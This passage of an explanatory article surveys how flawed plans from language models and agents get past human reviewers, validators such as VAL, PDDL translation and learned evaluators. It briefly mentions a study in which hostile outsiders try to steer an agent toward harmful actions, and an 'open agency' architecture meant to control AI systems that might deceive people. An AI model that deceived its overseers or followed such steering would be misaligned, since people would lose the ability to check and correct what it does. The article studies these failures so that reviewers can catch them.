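| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

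Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising it added 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The better-informed reviewers also rejected somewhat more harmless requests and took about twice as long as those with the short description. In the study, hostile outsiders try to steer the agent, so the rates may differ for ordinary planning mistakes.

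Participants in both studies had to respond to an approval screen, but users outside the laboratory can turn it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. That setting can raise a reviewer's miss rate to 100%. In 31 of the 105, including some where automatic approval was also a factor, the prompt had displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. These reports don't show how often review fails, because people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong.

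### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer who catches most errors in a one-hour experiment may do worse after months of reviewing mostly correct plans. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline in people who monitor machines and in people who search for rare objects.

In a 1993 study of automation-induced complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers perform two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed the same. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competing tasks, which a dispatcher who checks plans between phone calls would also have.

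In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured how the rarity of a target affects how often people miss it. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a target object, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, because people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

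Reading a plan is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, so these percentages don't apply directly to plan review. But they are a reason to doubt the miss rates in the experiments above. In the studies by Chen, He and Hossain and their colleagues, half of the language model's plans or the agent's requests were bad. Reviewers are likely to be more alert when they expect an error in every second plan than when they expect one in twenty.

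Weaker evidence from people who work with agents points the same way. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when rushed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers review requests less closely as requests accumulate during a session.

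Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them stricter. In Yan's experiment, some participants set rules in advance, such as always or never allowing the agent to spend money. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of out-of-scope actions that went ahead rose from 40% to 60%. In 114 of 140 cases, participants had chosen the rule "ask me", and they then approved most of what the agent asked. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue as a reason people approve too much.

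### How many flawed plans get through

A high miss rate matters less if the planner rarely makes mistakes. Let *f* be the share of flawed plans before review, *m* the miss rate and *a* the false alarm rate. The share of accepted plans that are flawed is then

*fm* / (*fm* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*))

Suppose a haulage firm replaces a poor planner with a better one. With the old planner, 30% of plans were flawed and the dispatcher missed 20% of them. With the new one, only 5% are flawed, but the dispatcher has become complacent and misses 50%. The false alarm rate is 5% in both cases. For every 1,000 plans:

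| | Old planner, alert dispatcher | New planner, complacent dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans before review | 300 | 50 |
| Flawed plans accepted | 60 | 25 |
| Sound plans accepted | 665 | 902.5 |
| Flawed share of accepted plans | 8.3% | 2.7% |

A system can get safer even as its reviewers get worse at catching errors. In this example, the dispatcher misses a much larger share of the new planner's errors, but fewer than half as many flawed plans reach the road. Even without review, the new planner would let through 50 flawed plans, fewer than the old planner did with careful review.

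Two things could reverse that conclusion. First, the firm might give the planner more work because it is good. If the planner handles more than 2.4 times as many tasks, it will produce more flawed plans in total than before, even at 25 per 1,000. Second, the remaining errors might be more expensive. A planner that no longer leaves out the unloading step may still send a truck to a low bridge, and total losses will rise if each remaining error costs more than 2.4 times as much as before.

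Review is useless when the reviewer accepts flawed plans as often as sound ones. In the formula, *m* then equals 1 − *a*, and the flawed share is the same after review as before. The 63 participants in the study by He and colleagues came close to this, with rates of 86% and 87%. If they had rejected every plan they distrusted, they would have discarded about one plan in seven, and the proportion of flawed plans among the rest would have barely changed.

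Better review can also produce many more false alarms when flaws are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests were flawed. With the short description in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers would accept 27.5 of the flawed requests and reject 79 of the 950 sound ones. With the organised evidence, they would accept 12 flawed requests but reject 135 sound ones. They would catch about 15 more errors and raise about 55 more false alarms. That is a good trade if an error loses a truck and a false alarm only prompts a second look, but a poor one if rejected deliveries are cancelled. This assumes that reviewers would stay as alert with 5% of requests flawed as they were with half flawed.

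### Remedies

One common proposal is that people should make their own plan before they see the computer's. The main reason to think this would work is that the pilots who drew their own routes thought more about how the storm might move. But those pilots never received a suggestion, so the experiment didn't test making a plan first and then comparing it with the computer's. Such a comparison could have helped on the second flight, where the pilots who went south into headwinds might have changed their minds after seeing the northern route. Layton and colleagues propose a variation in which the computer displays the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of the storm, and the pilot chooses. They warn that pilots might then fixate on the options displayed and miss a better one.

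Checking a plan one step at a time makes it easier to see what the system is doing. In the Japan trip task, participants who supervised each step could correct the assistant's choice of itinerary. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, this raised the share of correct outcomes from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of the trips still went wrong. Averaged over all six tasks, supervising the steps made no clear difference.

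Step-by-step checking also works poorly for errors of omission, such as a plan that never unloads the parcel. To catch these, the reviewer needs to see how the steps depend on one another. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared an ordinary chat record with a diagram of an agent's workflow. In one task, the agent read the existing customer reviews in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out old ones before adding more. The mistake was hard to detect from the finished spreadsheet, but the diagram showed that the two steps weren't connected. In Hossain and colleagues' study, however, a single sentence about an action's consequence did not help when the problem spanned several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the sentence or the plain log.

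In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at chosen intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Catching a mistake early saves redoing the later steps. However, completion time and preference don't measure the miss rate, and people might like a checkpoint even if they catch nothing there.

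Another approach forces reviewers to think before they answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Before their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps, another had to imagine what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

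The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than the group that imagined a failure. But it did not do significantly better than the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish that looking for assumptions helps. Participants considered imagining a failure more helpful, although the group that did so had the worst results.

A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first. Looking for assumptions now roughly halved the odds of a correct judgement compared with the control group, and the order of all four groups is reversed. Planted errors made judgements less accurate in the first analysis but more accurate in the second. Coding right and wrong answers the opposite way round in the second analysis would produce this pattern, though the paper treats both results as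 genuine. Until this conflict is resolved, the study is weak support for either exercise.

A firm can make flawed plans less rare in the dispatcher's queue by seeding errors. It secretly adds plans with known flaws, tells the dispatcher afterwards which ones the dispatcher missed, and removes them before anyone can carry them out. The results on rare targets suggest that this would keep people more alert, since they would find errors more often. In a queue of 200 plans with 10 real flaws, adding 10 seeded ones raises the flawed share from 5% to 9.5%. None of these experiments on plans and agents tested whether seeding lowers the miss rate.

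Seeding also lets the firm measure the miss rate, whether or not it makes dispatchers more alert. Without seeds, the firm learns about missed flaws only when a delivery fails. If a dispatcher accepts 10 of 40 seeded plans, the estimated miss rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 40%. That is precise enough to distinguish careful review from approving plans without reading them, provided the seeded flaws resemble real ones. An obvious flaw, such as a truck sent to an unknown town, would test only whether the dispatcher is reading the plans at all.

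Targeted review concentrates attention on the plans most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans are flawed, and that a rule such as "review every plan that uses a new road" selects 100 plans, 30 of them flawed. A dispatcher who reads only those 100 might stay alert, since almost a third are flawed, and miss only 20% of the flawed ones, or six plans. Another 20 flawed plans go through unread, for a total of 26. The complacent dispatcher who read all 1,000 plans let through 25. Targeted review would achieve nearly the same result with a tenth of the reading, and at a 5% false alarm rate the dispatcher would reject 3.5 sound plans instead of 47.5.

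Targeted review depends on the rule that selects which plans people read. If the rule found only 10 of the 50 flawed plans, the other 40 would go through unread. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends a version in which low-risk actions go ahead automatically and risky ones need approval, but presents it as an idea for future studies to test. Yan's participants could have created a similar system through their standing rules, but they mostly chose to keep deciding case by case.

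### Does fluent writing make flaws harder to see?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluency. To do that, researchers would need to present the same flawed plans in two forms, such as a terse list of actions and confident prose with reasons, then show each form to different reviewers and compare the miss rates. They would also need to include sound plans in both forms, because fluent writing might make reviewers accept more plans of every kind.

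Each existing study lacks part of this design. Chen and colleagues translated the symbolic planner's output into ordinary language, so both planners' plans were easy to read, but one planner was always right. The study by He and colleagues used only one language model. Hossain and colleagues changed the evidence on the screen, and Ghosh and colleagues changed the questions reviewers had to answer.

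The flight-planning experiment shows that people can accept a flawed plan without any persuasive text. The program gave the pilots a line on a map with figures for time and fuel. Ten experienced pilots received this plan automatically, and four of them chose to fly between the storms. A language model's explanation might have persuaded more of them, or it might have included the forecast and given them a reason to doubt the plan.

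## Checking plans against a formal model

A validator processes only a list of actions and the PDDL files, so fluent prose doesn't affect its result. It also checks every plan equally thoroughly. VAL, which checked many of the plans in the experiments above, began as a tool for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Its developers describe how it works in *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004).

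### A flawed delivery in VAL

Suppose VAL receives the plan "load, drive to C, unload". It starts from the initial state and applies one action at a time, comparing each action's preconditions with the current state. The roads never change, so the table leaves them out of the state:

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Truck at A, parcel at A |
| Load at A | Truck at A: true. Parcel at A: true | Truck at A, parcel in truck |
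| Drive from A to C | Truck at A: true. Road from A to C: false | None, because the plan fails here |

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that the plan failed. A more detailed report names the action at fault, and a further option gives advice on what would have to change. Here the advice amounts to "set *road from A to C* to true". VAL produces this advice by listing the facts in the precondition that don't hold. The advice helps most when preconditions are long. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine with a complicated start-up condition that fails only because nobody has switched the machine on.

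The advice only identifies the condition that must be made true, and no action in the delivery task can build a road, so the dispatcher has to work out that the truck should go through B. The advice is more useful for the plan "load, drive to B, drive to C". Every step passes but the final goal check fails, and VAL's advice is to make "parcel at C" true, which only unloading can do. When only one action could supply a missing condition, VAL can add that action itself.

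Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, used the plan validator VAL to check plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander that had failed on arrival in 2003. One plan called for microscope pictures of a rock but included no step to focus the microscope or move it to the rock. VAL detected both omissions and proposed a focusing step and an arm movement. The arm movement came too late for the focusing, so the repaired plan was also flawed. VAL stopped after each round of repairs so that a person could accept or change them.

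Quantities that change continuously make validation harder. A battery must stay above its minimum charge throughout an action, so checking it at the start and end isn't enough. Howey and colleagues give the example of the condition *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but about −0.44 at *t* = 0.5. VAL has to find where such curves cross zero. It can do so for polynomials and some exponential functions, but not for every equation a modeller could write.

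### What acceptance guarantees

For a plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ in the basic form of PDDL, a validator starts from *s*₀ = I and applies each action's effects in turn to get the states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. It accepts the plan exactly when

- PRE(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ for every step *i*, and
- G ⊆ *s*ₙ.

A plan with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 of these updates, however many states the task has, so a validator can check plans for tasks far too large to search exhaustively.

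A correct validator has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of zero when judged against the model. But validators can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that VAL's C++ code contains many optimisations for speed, and argue for validating plans with theorem-proving technology, especially in safety-critical applications.

A plan can pass the check even if the model doesn't match the world, the goal isn't what the user wanted, or the plan isn't optimal. If a plan fails the check, a different plan might still achieve the goal.

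### A language model in a loop with a validator

The position paper in which Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan also proposed a way to use them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a loop:

1. The system puts the task into a prompt.
2. The language model proposes a plan.
3. A set of critics checks the plan. For a delivery, VAL can be the only critic, while a travel planner might need another one for the budget.
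4. If every critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise the system adds the objections to the prompt and asks for another plan.
6. When the attempts or the money run out, the system reports that it found no valid plan.

In the delivery task, the model might first generate the plan "load, drive to C, unload". VAL reports that there is no road from A to C. The model then generates "load, drive to B, drive to C", and VAL reports that the parcel isn't at C. The third plan adds "unload" at the end, and VAL accepts it.

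The loop is sound if its critics are sound. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), which applies the design to travel and scheduling tasks, explains that the loop's completeness depends on the language model. If the model never proposes driving through B, the loop will never find a plan that delivers the parcel.

Kambhampati and colleagues prefer programs to people as critics. Repeatedly prompting a model takes too much of a person's time on complex problems, and someone who knows the answer can steer the model towards it without noticing. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

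The loop returns only plans that the critics have accepted, so it turns silent failures into loud ones, at least for flaws that the critics can detect. In the o1-preview test with ordinary names, the critics would have rejected the 54 full plans for impossible tasks, and the loop would have asked for new plans until the budget ran out. As with a symbolic planner's timeout, the user could not have told from the final message whether the task was impossible or merely hard. VAL can only check plans, so confirming the model's 27 correct claims of impossibility would have taken an exhaustive search or a certificate.

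Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview into such a loop on five sets of difficult tasks:

| Tasks | Correct without the loop | Correct with the loop | Rounds | Ceiling for retries without feedback | Cost without and with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking, 20 or more steps (110) | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 85% | $52, $139 |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 61% | $43, $203 |
| Graph colouring (50) | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% | $27, $56 |
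| Travel planning (180) | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% | $68, $432 |
| Trip planning, ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% | $131, $535 |

Some of the improvement would have happened without any objections, because the model got more attempts. If a model solves a share *p* of the tasks on its first attempt, *n* independent attempts can solve at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of them on average, and fewer if some tasks are harder than others. The fifth column shows this maximum. Only the block-stacking result is clearly above it, so the objections probably helped there. On the other tasks, extra attempts alone might explain the gains. The experiment didn't test retries without feedback, and Valmeekam and colleagues say they can't tell how o1 uses the objections.

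The guarantee matters even where the loop solves few tasks. Alone, o1-preview solved 8 of the 200 trip-planning tasks and had no external check to flag its 192 failures. With the loop, a user would get 31 correct plans and, for the other 169 tasks, a report that the system had found none.

A cheap model can also benefit. GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of a set of calendar-scheduling tasks for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds. The reasoning model o1-mini solved 94% in a single attempt for $2.70.

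These models date from 2024, and stronger ones should need fewer rounds. The guarantee comes from the critics, so it doesn't depend on which model is used. Several newer systems apply the loop to the domain model instead of the plan, because many users have no domain model to check a plan against.

### A valid plan for the wrong task

A dispatcher who can describe a delivery in a sentence usually can't write PDDL, so researchers have language models translate the description into PDDL and let a symbolic planner find the plan. The planner is still sound, but only with respect to the PDDL files the language model wrote.

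Suppose the dispatcher writes: "Take the paint and the flour from A to C. Never put them in the truck together." The language model gets the towns, roads, parcels and goal right, but writes the loading action without the second sentence:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?t - truck ?x - town)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?x) (at ?t ?x))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?x))))
```

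The planner returns six steps: load the paint, load the flour, drive to B, drive to C, unload the paint, unload the flour. VAL accepts the plan because it checks it against the same files the planner used. The dispatcher then gets a validated plan that does what the request ruled out.

A correct plan takes ten steps, because the truck has to make two trips. The omission makes the flawed plan shorter, so it can look more efficient. The fix is to add the precondition "the truck is empty" to the loading action, have loading make that fact false and unloading make it true again, and list it in the initial state. VAL would then reject the six-step plan at the second loading.

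Other translation errors are loud because a planner exposes them as soon as it runs. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists undeclared objects, inconsistent use of predicates and missing initial facts as errors that can make a task invalid or unsolvable. But a missing precondition or goal condition makes the task easier to solve, so the planner reports no error.

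### How often the translation is right

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether planning tasks keep their meaning when language models translate them from English into PDDL. They gave the models a domain file and an English description, and asked for the file with the objects, initial state and goal. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. For almost 70% of the descriptions, a planner could have found a plan for the wrong task.

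Two files can describe the same task in different words, so comparing their text isn't enough. Zuo and colleagues' program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, and adds to the goal every fact that must be true in all reachable goal states. For example, the goal "parcel at C" means the same as "parcel at C and a road joins B and C", because no action can remove the road. The program then searches for a one-to-one pairing of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

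The 24.8% figure probably overstates the danger to users. Many files failed because the models added object types, such as "ball" or "room", that the supplied domain didn't use. The score rose considerably when the researchers ignored these additions, and some of the files would presumably have led to working plans. Additional training raised the best model's score to 34.2%. The models are old, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, still cites the range from 24.8% to 34.2% for semantic correctness in PDDL.

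Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, tested nine newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the other half of the job. The models wrote the domain file for about 100 domains, using one of three procedures. A checker returned error messages, and each model had up to three chances to correct its file:

| Procedure | Passes the checker at first | Passes after corrections | Precondition score | Effect score |
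|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole domain at once | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| Write one action at a time | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| Write each part of each action separately | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6 | 70.0 |

The last two columns show scores after corrections. The scores measure overlap with a reference model on a scale from 0 to 100, and both missing and extra conditions lower them. Files that fail the checker appear to count as zero. A score of 64 therefore doesn't mean that 36% of the preconditions are missing, and a model with different preconditions may still produce good plans.

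Preconditions scored lower than effects with all three procedures. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary descriptions tend to state what an action does but leave out what it requires. A missing precondition can cause a silent failure, as with the low bridge.

More detailed error messages helped the models repair their files, but correction rounds beyond the third made the files worse overall. The checker can report a missing declaration or a mismatched type, but it can't detect that the file omits a rule, such as the requirement that the truck be empty.

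Unusual requests make translation harder. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one sentence to familiar planning tasks, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." This typically halved the number of correct plans, whether the language model planned directly or wrote a formal description for another program to solve. Some of the added sentences make a task impossible, such as a rule that no stack may ever be more than one block high when the goal is a stack of two. A system that overlooks such a rule returns a plan when it should have reported failure.

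The most encouraging result comes from *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026). The system writes the domain and task files, runs VAL and Fast Downward on them, and selects what to fix next, for up to 50 rounds. A second language-model component compares the resulting plan with the user's description. It isn't given the PDDL files, so an omission in them can't influence it directly. In one domain, where a robot arm moves rings between pegs, language models often produced plans that took a ring from underneath another. The second component can detect this error even though the description never states that such a move is impossible.

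Laule and colleagues ran the final plans in simulators that the system had never used. The plans worked for 89.6% of 106 tasks, compared with at most 45.3% for adapted versions of earlier translation methods and 74.5% for language models that planned directly. The tasks came from only four domains, three of which are well known. Unlike *Planetarium*, this test checks whether the plan works, not whether the files match the description, so a model without the "truck is empty" rule would pass on every task with a single parcel.

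### Catching translation errors

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, write that most translation systems use VAL to check syntax and rarely address deeper faults such as missing preconditions. Checking whether the planner finds a plan doesn't reliably catch these faults and can even favour bad models, because deleting a precondition can make an unsolvable task solvable. A system that revises its files until the planner finds a plan may therefore replace a loud failure with a silent one.

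One remedy is to compare several models of the same task. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) has several copies of a language model write each action, then combines the versions. With *N* copies and *M* actions, there are *N*ᴹ possible combinations, so ten copies and three actions give 1,000. The variety is meant to cover the different ways a description can be read, so that one version matches what the user intended. It also raises the chance that a planner can solve at least one combination. Under the paper's assumptions, the increase is from less than 0.0001% with a single copy to more than 95% with several.

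A solvable model can still be wrong, so a second program compares the meaning of each action's description with that of its PDDL version and discards poor matches. The researchers train it partly on correct actions with a condition removed, so that it learns to recognise the kind of omission that a planner can't detect.

Disagreement between formal models can also show where a request was misunderstood. Suppose three language models each translate the paint-and-flour request into a formal model, using the same action names, and only one includes the rule about separate trips. If VAL checks every plan against every formal model, the ten-step plan passes in all three, but the six-step plan fails in the one with the rule. The dispatcher can then clarify whether the paint and the flour may travel together.

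The comparison is less useful if the models make the same mistakes. If each of the three omits the rule 30% of the time, all three omit it in 2.7% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 30% when they always omit it together. Rules that people leave unstated seem especially likely to be missing from every version.

Another remedy is to test a model on plans already known to work or fail. In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher start from a plan that is known to work but that the model rejects, and automatically change the model to accept it. Good plans can reveal that a model is too strict, but they can't reveal a missing precondition, because a model without that precondition still accepts them. To find a missing precondition, the dispatcher must check that the model rejects bad plans, such as one that loads both parcels at once.

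The planner can search for bad plans. The dispatcher sets the forbidden situation, paint and flour in the truck together, as the goal. With the flawed model, the planner returns a two-step plan, which proves that the rule is missing. With the corrected model, it reports that no plan exists. The engineer who asked whether any sequence of operations could open the valve used the same method. The method requires the user to specify what must never happen, and it fails if the language model mistranslates that too.

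A system can also describe the formal model to the user in plain language. If a language model that has seen the original request writes the description, it might include the missing rule, and the user would approve a rule that isn't in the file. A fixed template avoids this by producing sentences from the PDDL alone, such as "The truck can load a parcel if both are in the same town." The dispatcher still has to notice what that sentence omits, and the experiments on plan review suggest that people often overlook omissions. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, tools that ask users to resolve ambiguities reduce errors of meaning but don't eliminate them.

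An expert who can read PDDL could inspect the file directly, but this is slow. *Planning in the Dark* cites an earlier project in which an expert took 59 rounds to correct the model of one domain. The expert may also interpret the request differently from the user. Someone who asks a robot to shelve new books may want them sorted by category, or may just want them off the floor quickly.

All these methods need an independent source for what the user meant. Benchmarks have a reference model for this, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a new domain has none.

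### Tasks without a usable model

Some tasks don't fit into a classical planning model. Katz and colleagues take examples from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use apps on a person's behalf. Whether a payment goes through may depend on the app's response, which nobody knows in advance. "Pay all my friends" refers to a list that the agent hasn't seen yet, but a classical task file must name every object at the start. The agent may also have to read results spread over several pages or convert data from one tool's format to another's, which needs ordinary program code.

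Katz and colleagues suggest having the language model write a program for such tasks, since a program can include loops and react to responses. Developers can test the program on sample tasks before using it, but passing those tests doesn't guarantee that it will work on other tasks.

Goals can be just as hard to formalise. The developers of VAL mention goals that are political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) adds style and quality, which it suggests language models could judge.

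A partial model is still useful. The developers of VAL recommend modelling the essentials and checking whether a plan is at least executable. A haulage firm could use VAL to confirm that every road on a route exists and that the truck has room for each parcel, and let the dispatcher decide whether the truck should pass a school when children are arriving.

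## Learned evaluators and monitoring during execution

Unlike a validator, a language model can evaluate matters outside the domain model, such as whether a truck should pass a school while children are arriving. But it can accept a plan that breaks a rule in its own prompt. Whether a learned evaluator makes silent failures rarer depends on its miss rate and on the rest of the system, including what happens after it rejects a plan.

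### Who proposes, evaluates, decides and acts

Eric Drexler describes an "open agency", an architecture that divides the work of a single AI agent among separate components. Generative models propose several plans, and critics compare them and help to select one. Task agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Drexler wants people to guide the process, so they would presumably make the final choice of plan. He has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but notes that the pattern also fits travel planning, where an agent's bounded task is to make reservations.

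Drexler proposed this arrangement mainly to keep powerful AI systems under control, including systems that might deceive people. It can also help with honest mistakes, the only kind considered here, because a person or a program can inspect a written plan before anyone acts on it. Despite its similar name, davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* is a separate proposal, which his later programme, Safeguarded AI, has largely replaced.

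The open agency model describes roles but does not specify which systems fill them. In a companion article, Drexler argues that language models can readily play many roles. One language model could therefore write the plan, criticise it and carry it out. A false belief about the road to C could then affect all three roles, even though they are nominally separate.

A separate role helps only if whoever fills it has enough information to notice a mistake. For the delivery, that means roughly the following:

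| Role | What it needs to receive | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The full request, and a way to answer "no plan" | It writes a plan for an impossible task |
| Evaluator | The request, the map and the rules, as well as the plan | It can judge only whether "drive to C" sounds sensible |
| Dispatcher, who decides | Objections, rejected plans and the number of attempts | The twentieth attempt looks the same as the first |
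| Driver or software agent | The purpose and expected result of each step | It carries on after a step has failed |
| Monitor | Expected results, and observations from another source than the agent | It passes on the agent's own report of success |

Drexler adds in a note that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This rule would remove some bad plans, but it would accept a flawed plan with a fluent explanation and might reject a valid plan that a symbolic planner produced without an explanation.

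### How well language models judge plans

Some recent models judge simple plans almost perfectly. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 descriptions of planning tasks together with finished plans, and asked whether each plan was valid. They also tried a second method, in which the model translated the task and the plan into a formal model and a separate program checked it. The miss rates and false alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall that they report:

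| Evaluator | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, judging directly | 99.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5, translating for a checker | 95.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 80.4% | 2.9% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, translating for a checker | 52.1% | 40% | 54% | 34.6% |

The formal check made both models less accurate because its verdicts are only as reliable as the translation it checks. Accuracy is also a poor summary of GPT-4o's direct judgements. The model misjudged one plan in five, but nearly all of its errors were false alarms, which waste time without approving a bad plan.

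These results come from a single simplified benchmark that supplied the plans, so neither model was judging its own. Evaluators did worse on household tasks in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025). OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the flaws in one pass, and 93% of its objections were correct. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false objections but found only 68% of the flaws. A rule-based program found 22%. Household tasks rarely come with a full list of preconditions, so the evaluator has to supply some itself. This is one likely reason for the gap between the earlier 0.5% and the 20% of flaws that o4-mini missed.

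Earlier results were much worse, especially when a model judged its own plans. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on block-stacking tasks. It solved 40% unaided, 55% when it could criticise and revise its plans, and 87% when a sound verifier criticised them instead. With disguised names for the actions and objects, self-criticism reduced the score from 4% to zero.

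Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, 2025) got much better results with models from October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, criticised it and tried again, for up to ten rounds. On block-stacking tasks with three to five blocks, its success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with a majority vote among five critiques in each round, and to 91.5% with a validator as the critic. The same self-critique method without voting raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5% but did not improve the smaller Gemma 2 27B on these tasks.

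Much of the improvement came from the instructions to the critic. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critic's prompt one after another, using tasks with up to seven blocks on which about 56% of the first plans were valid:

| What the critic's prompt contained | Valid plans at the end |
|---|---|
| The rules, a procedure for checking an action, and an instruction to check every action | 79.5% |
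| The procedure and the instruction, without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only the instruction to check every action | 64.0% |
| Only a request to verify the plan by reasoning about it | 57.5% |

The procedure calls for the model to simulate the plan as VAL does, writing out the new state after each action. With the weakest prompt, the model averaged only 1.7 rounds per task although almost half of its first plans were flawed, so it must have accepted many of those plans immediately. A developer who simply asks a model "Is this plan correct?" may get little more than another judgment of how plausible the plan sounds.

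Even with good instructions, the critic most often erred by accepting a flawed plan, and it very rarely rejected a valid one. These mistaken acceptances accumulated over the rounds because the process replaced rejected plans until the critic accepted one.

### Evaluators that miss the same flaws

A second evaluator helps only if it catches flawed plans that the first one misses. Suppose a planner produces 100 flawed plans and each of two evaluators misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second evaluator catches, on average, nine of the ten plans that the first one missed. If both miss the same plans, all ten still get through, and the second evaluator uses more computation without improving detection.

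Real evaluators fall somewhere in between. For two evaluators with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the share of flawed plans that both accept is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations. They showed language models pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them known to be better, and recorded which model chose the wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With miss rates of 10%, the correlations from this study would have the following effect:

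| Pair of evaluators | Correlation | Flawed plans that both accept, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0 |
| One frontier model and one smaller open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| Two of ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| Two of the three frontier models | 0.56 | 6.0 |
| Identical misses | 1 | 10.0 |

The table assumes that errors on plans are as closely related as errors on pairs of answers, which nobody appears to have tested. It also overstates the mixed pair's performance, since the open-weight models were right only about two-thirds of the time and would probably miss more than 10% of flaws.

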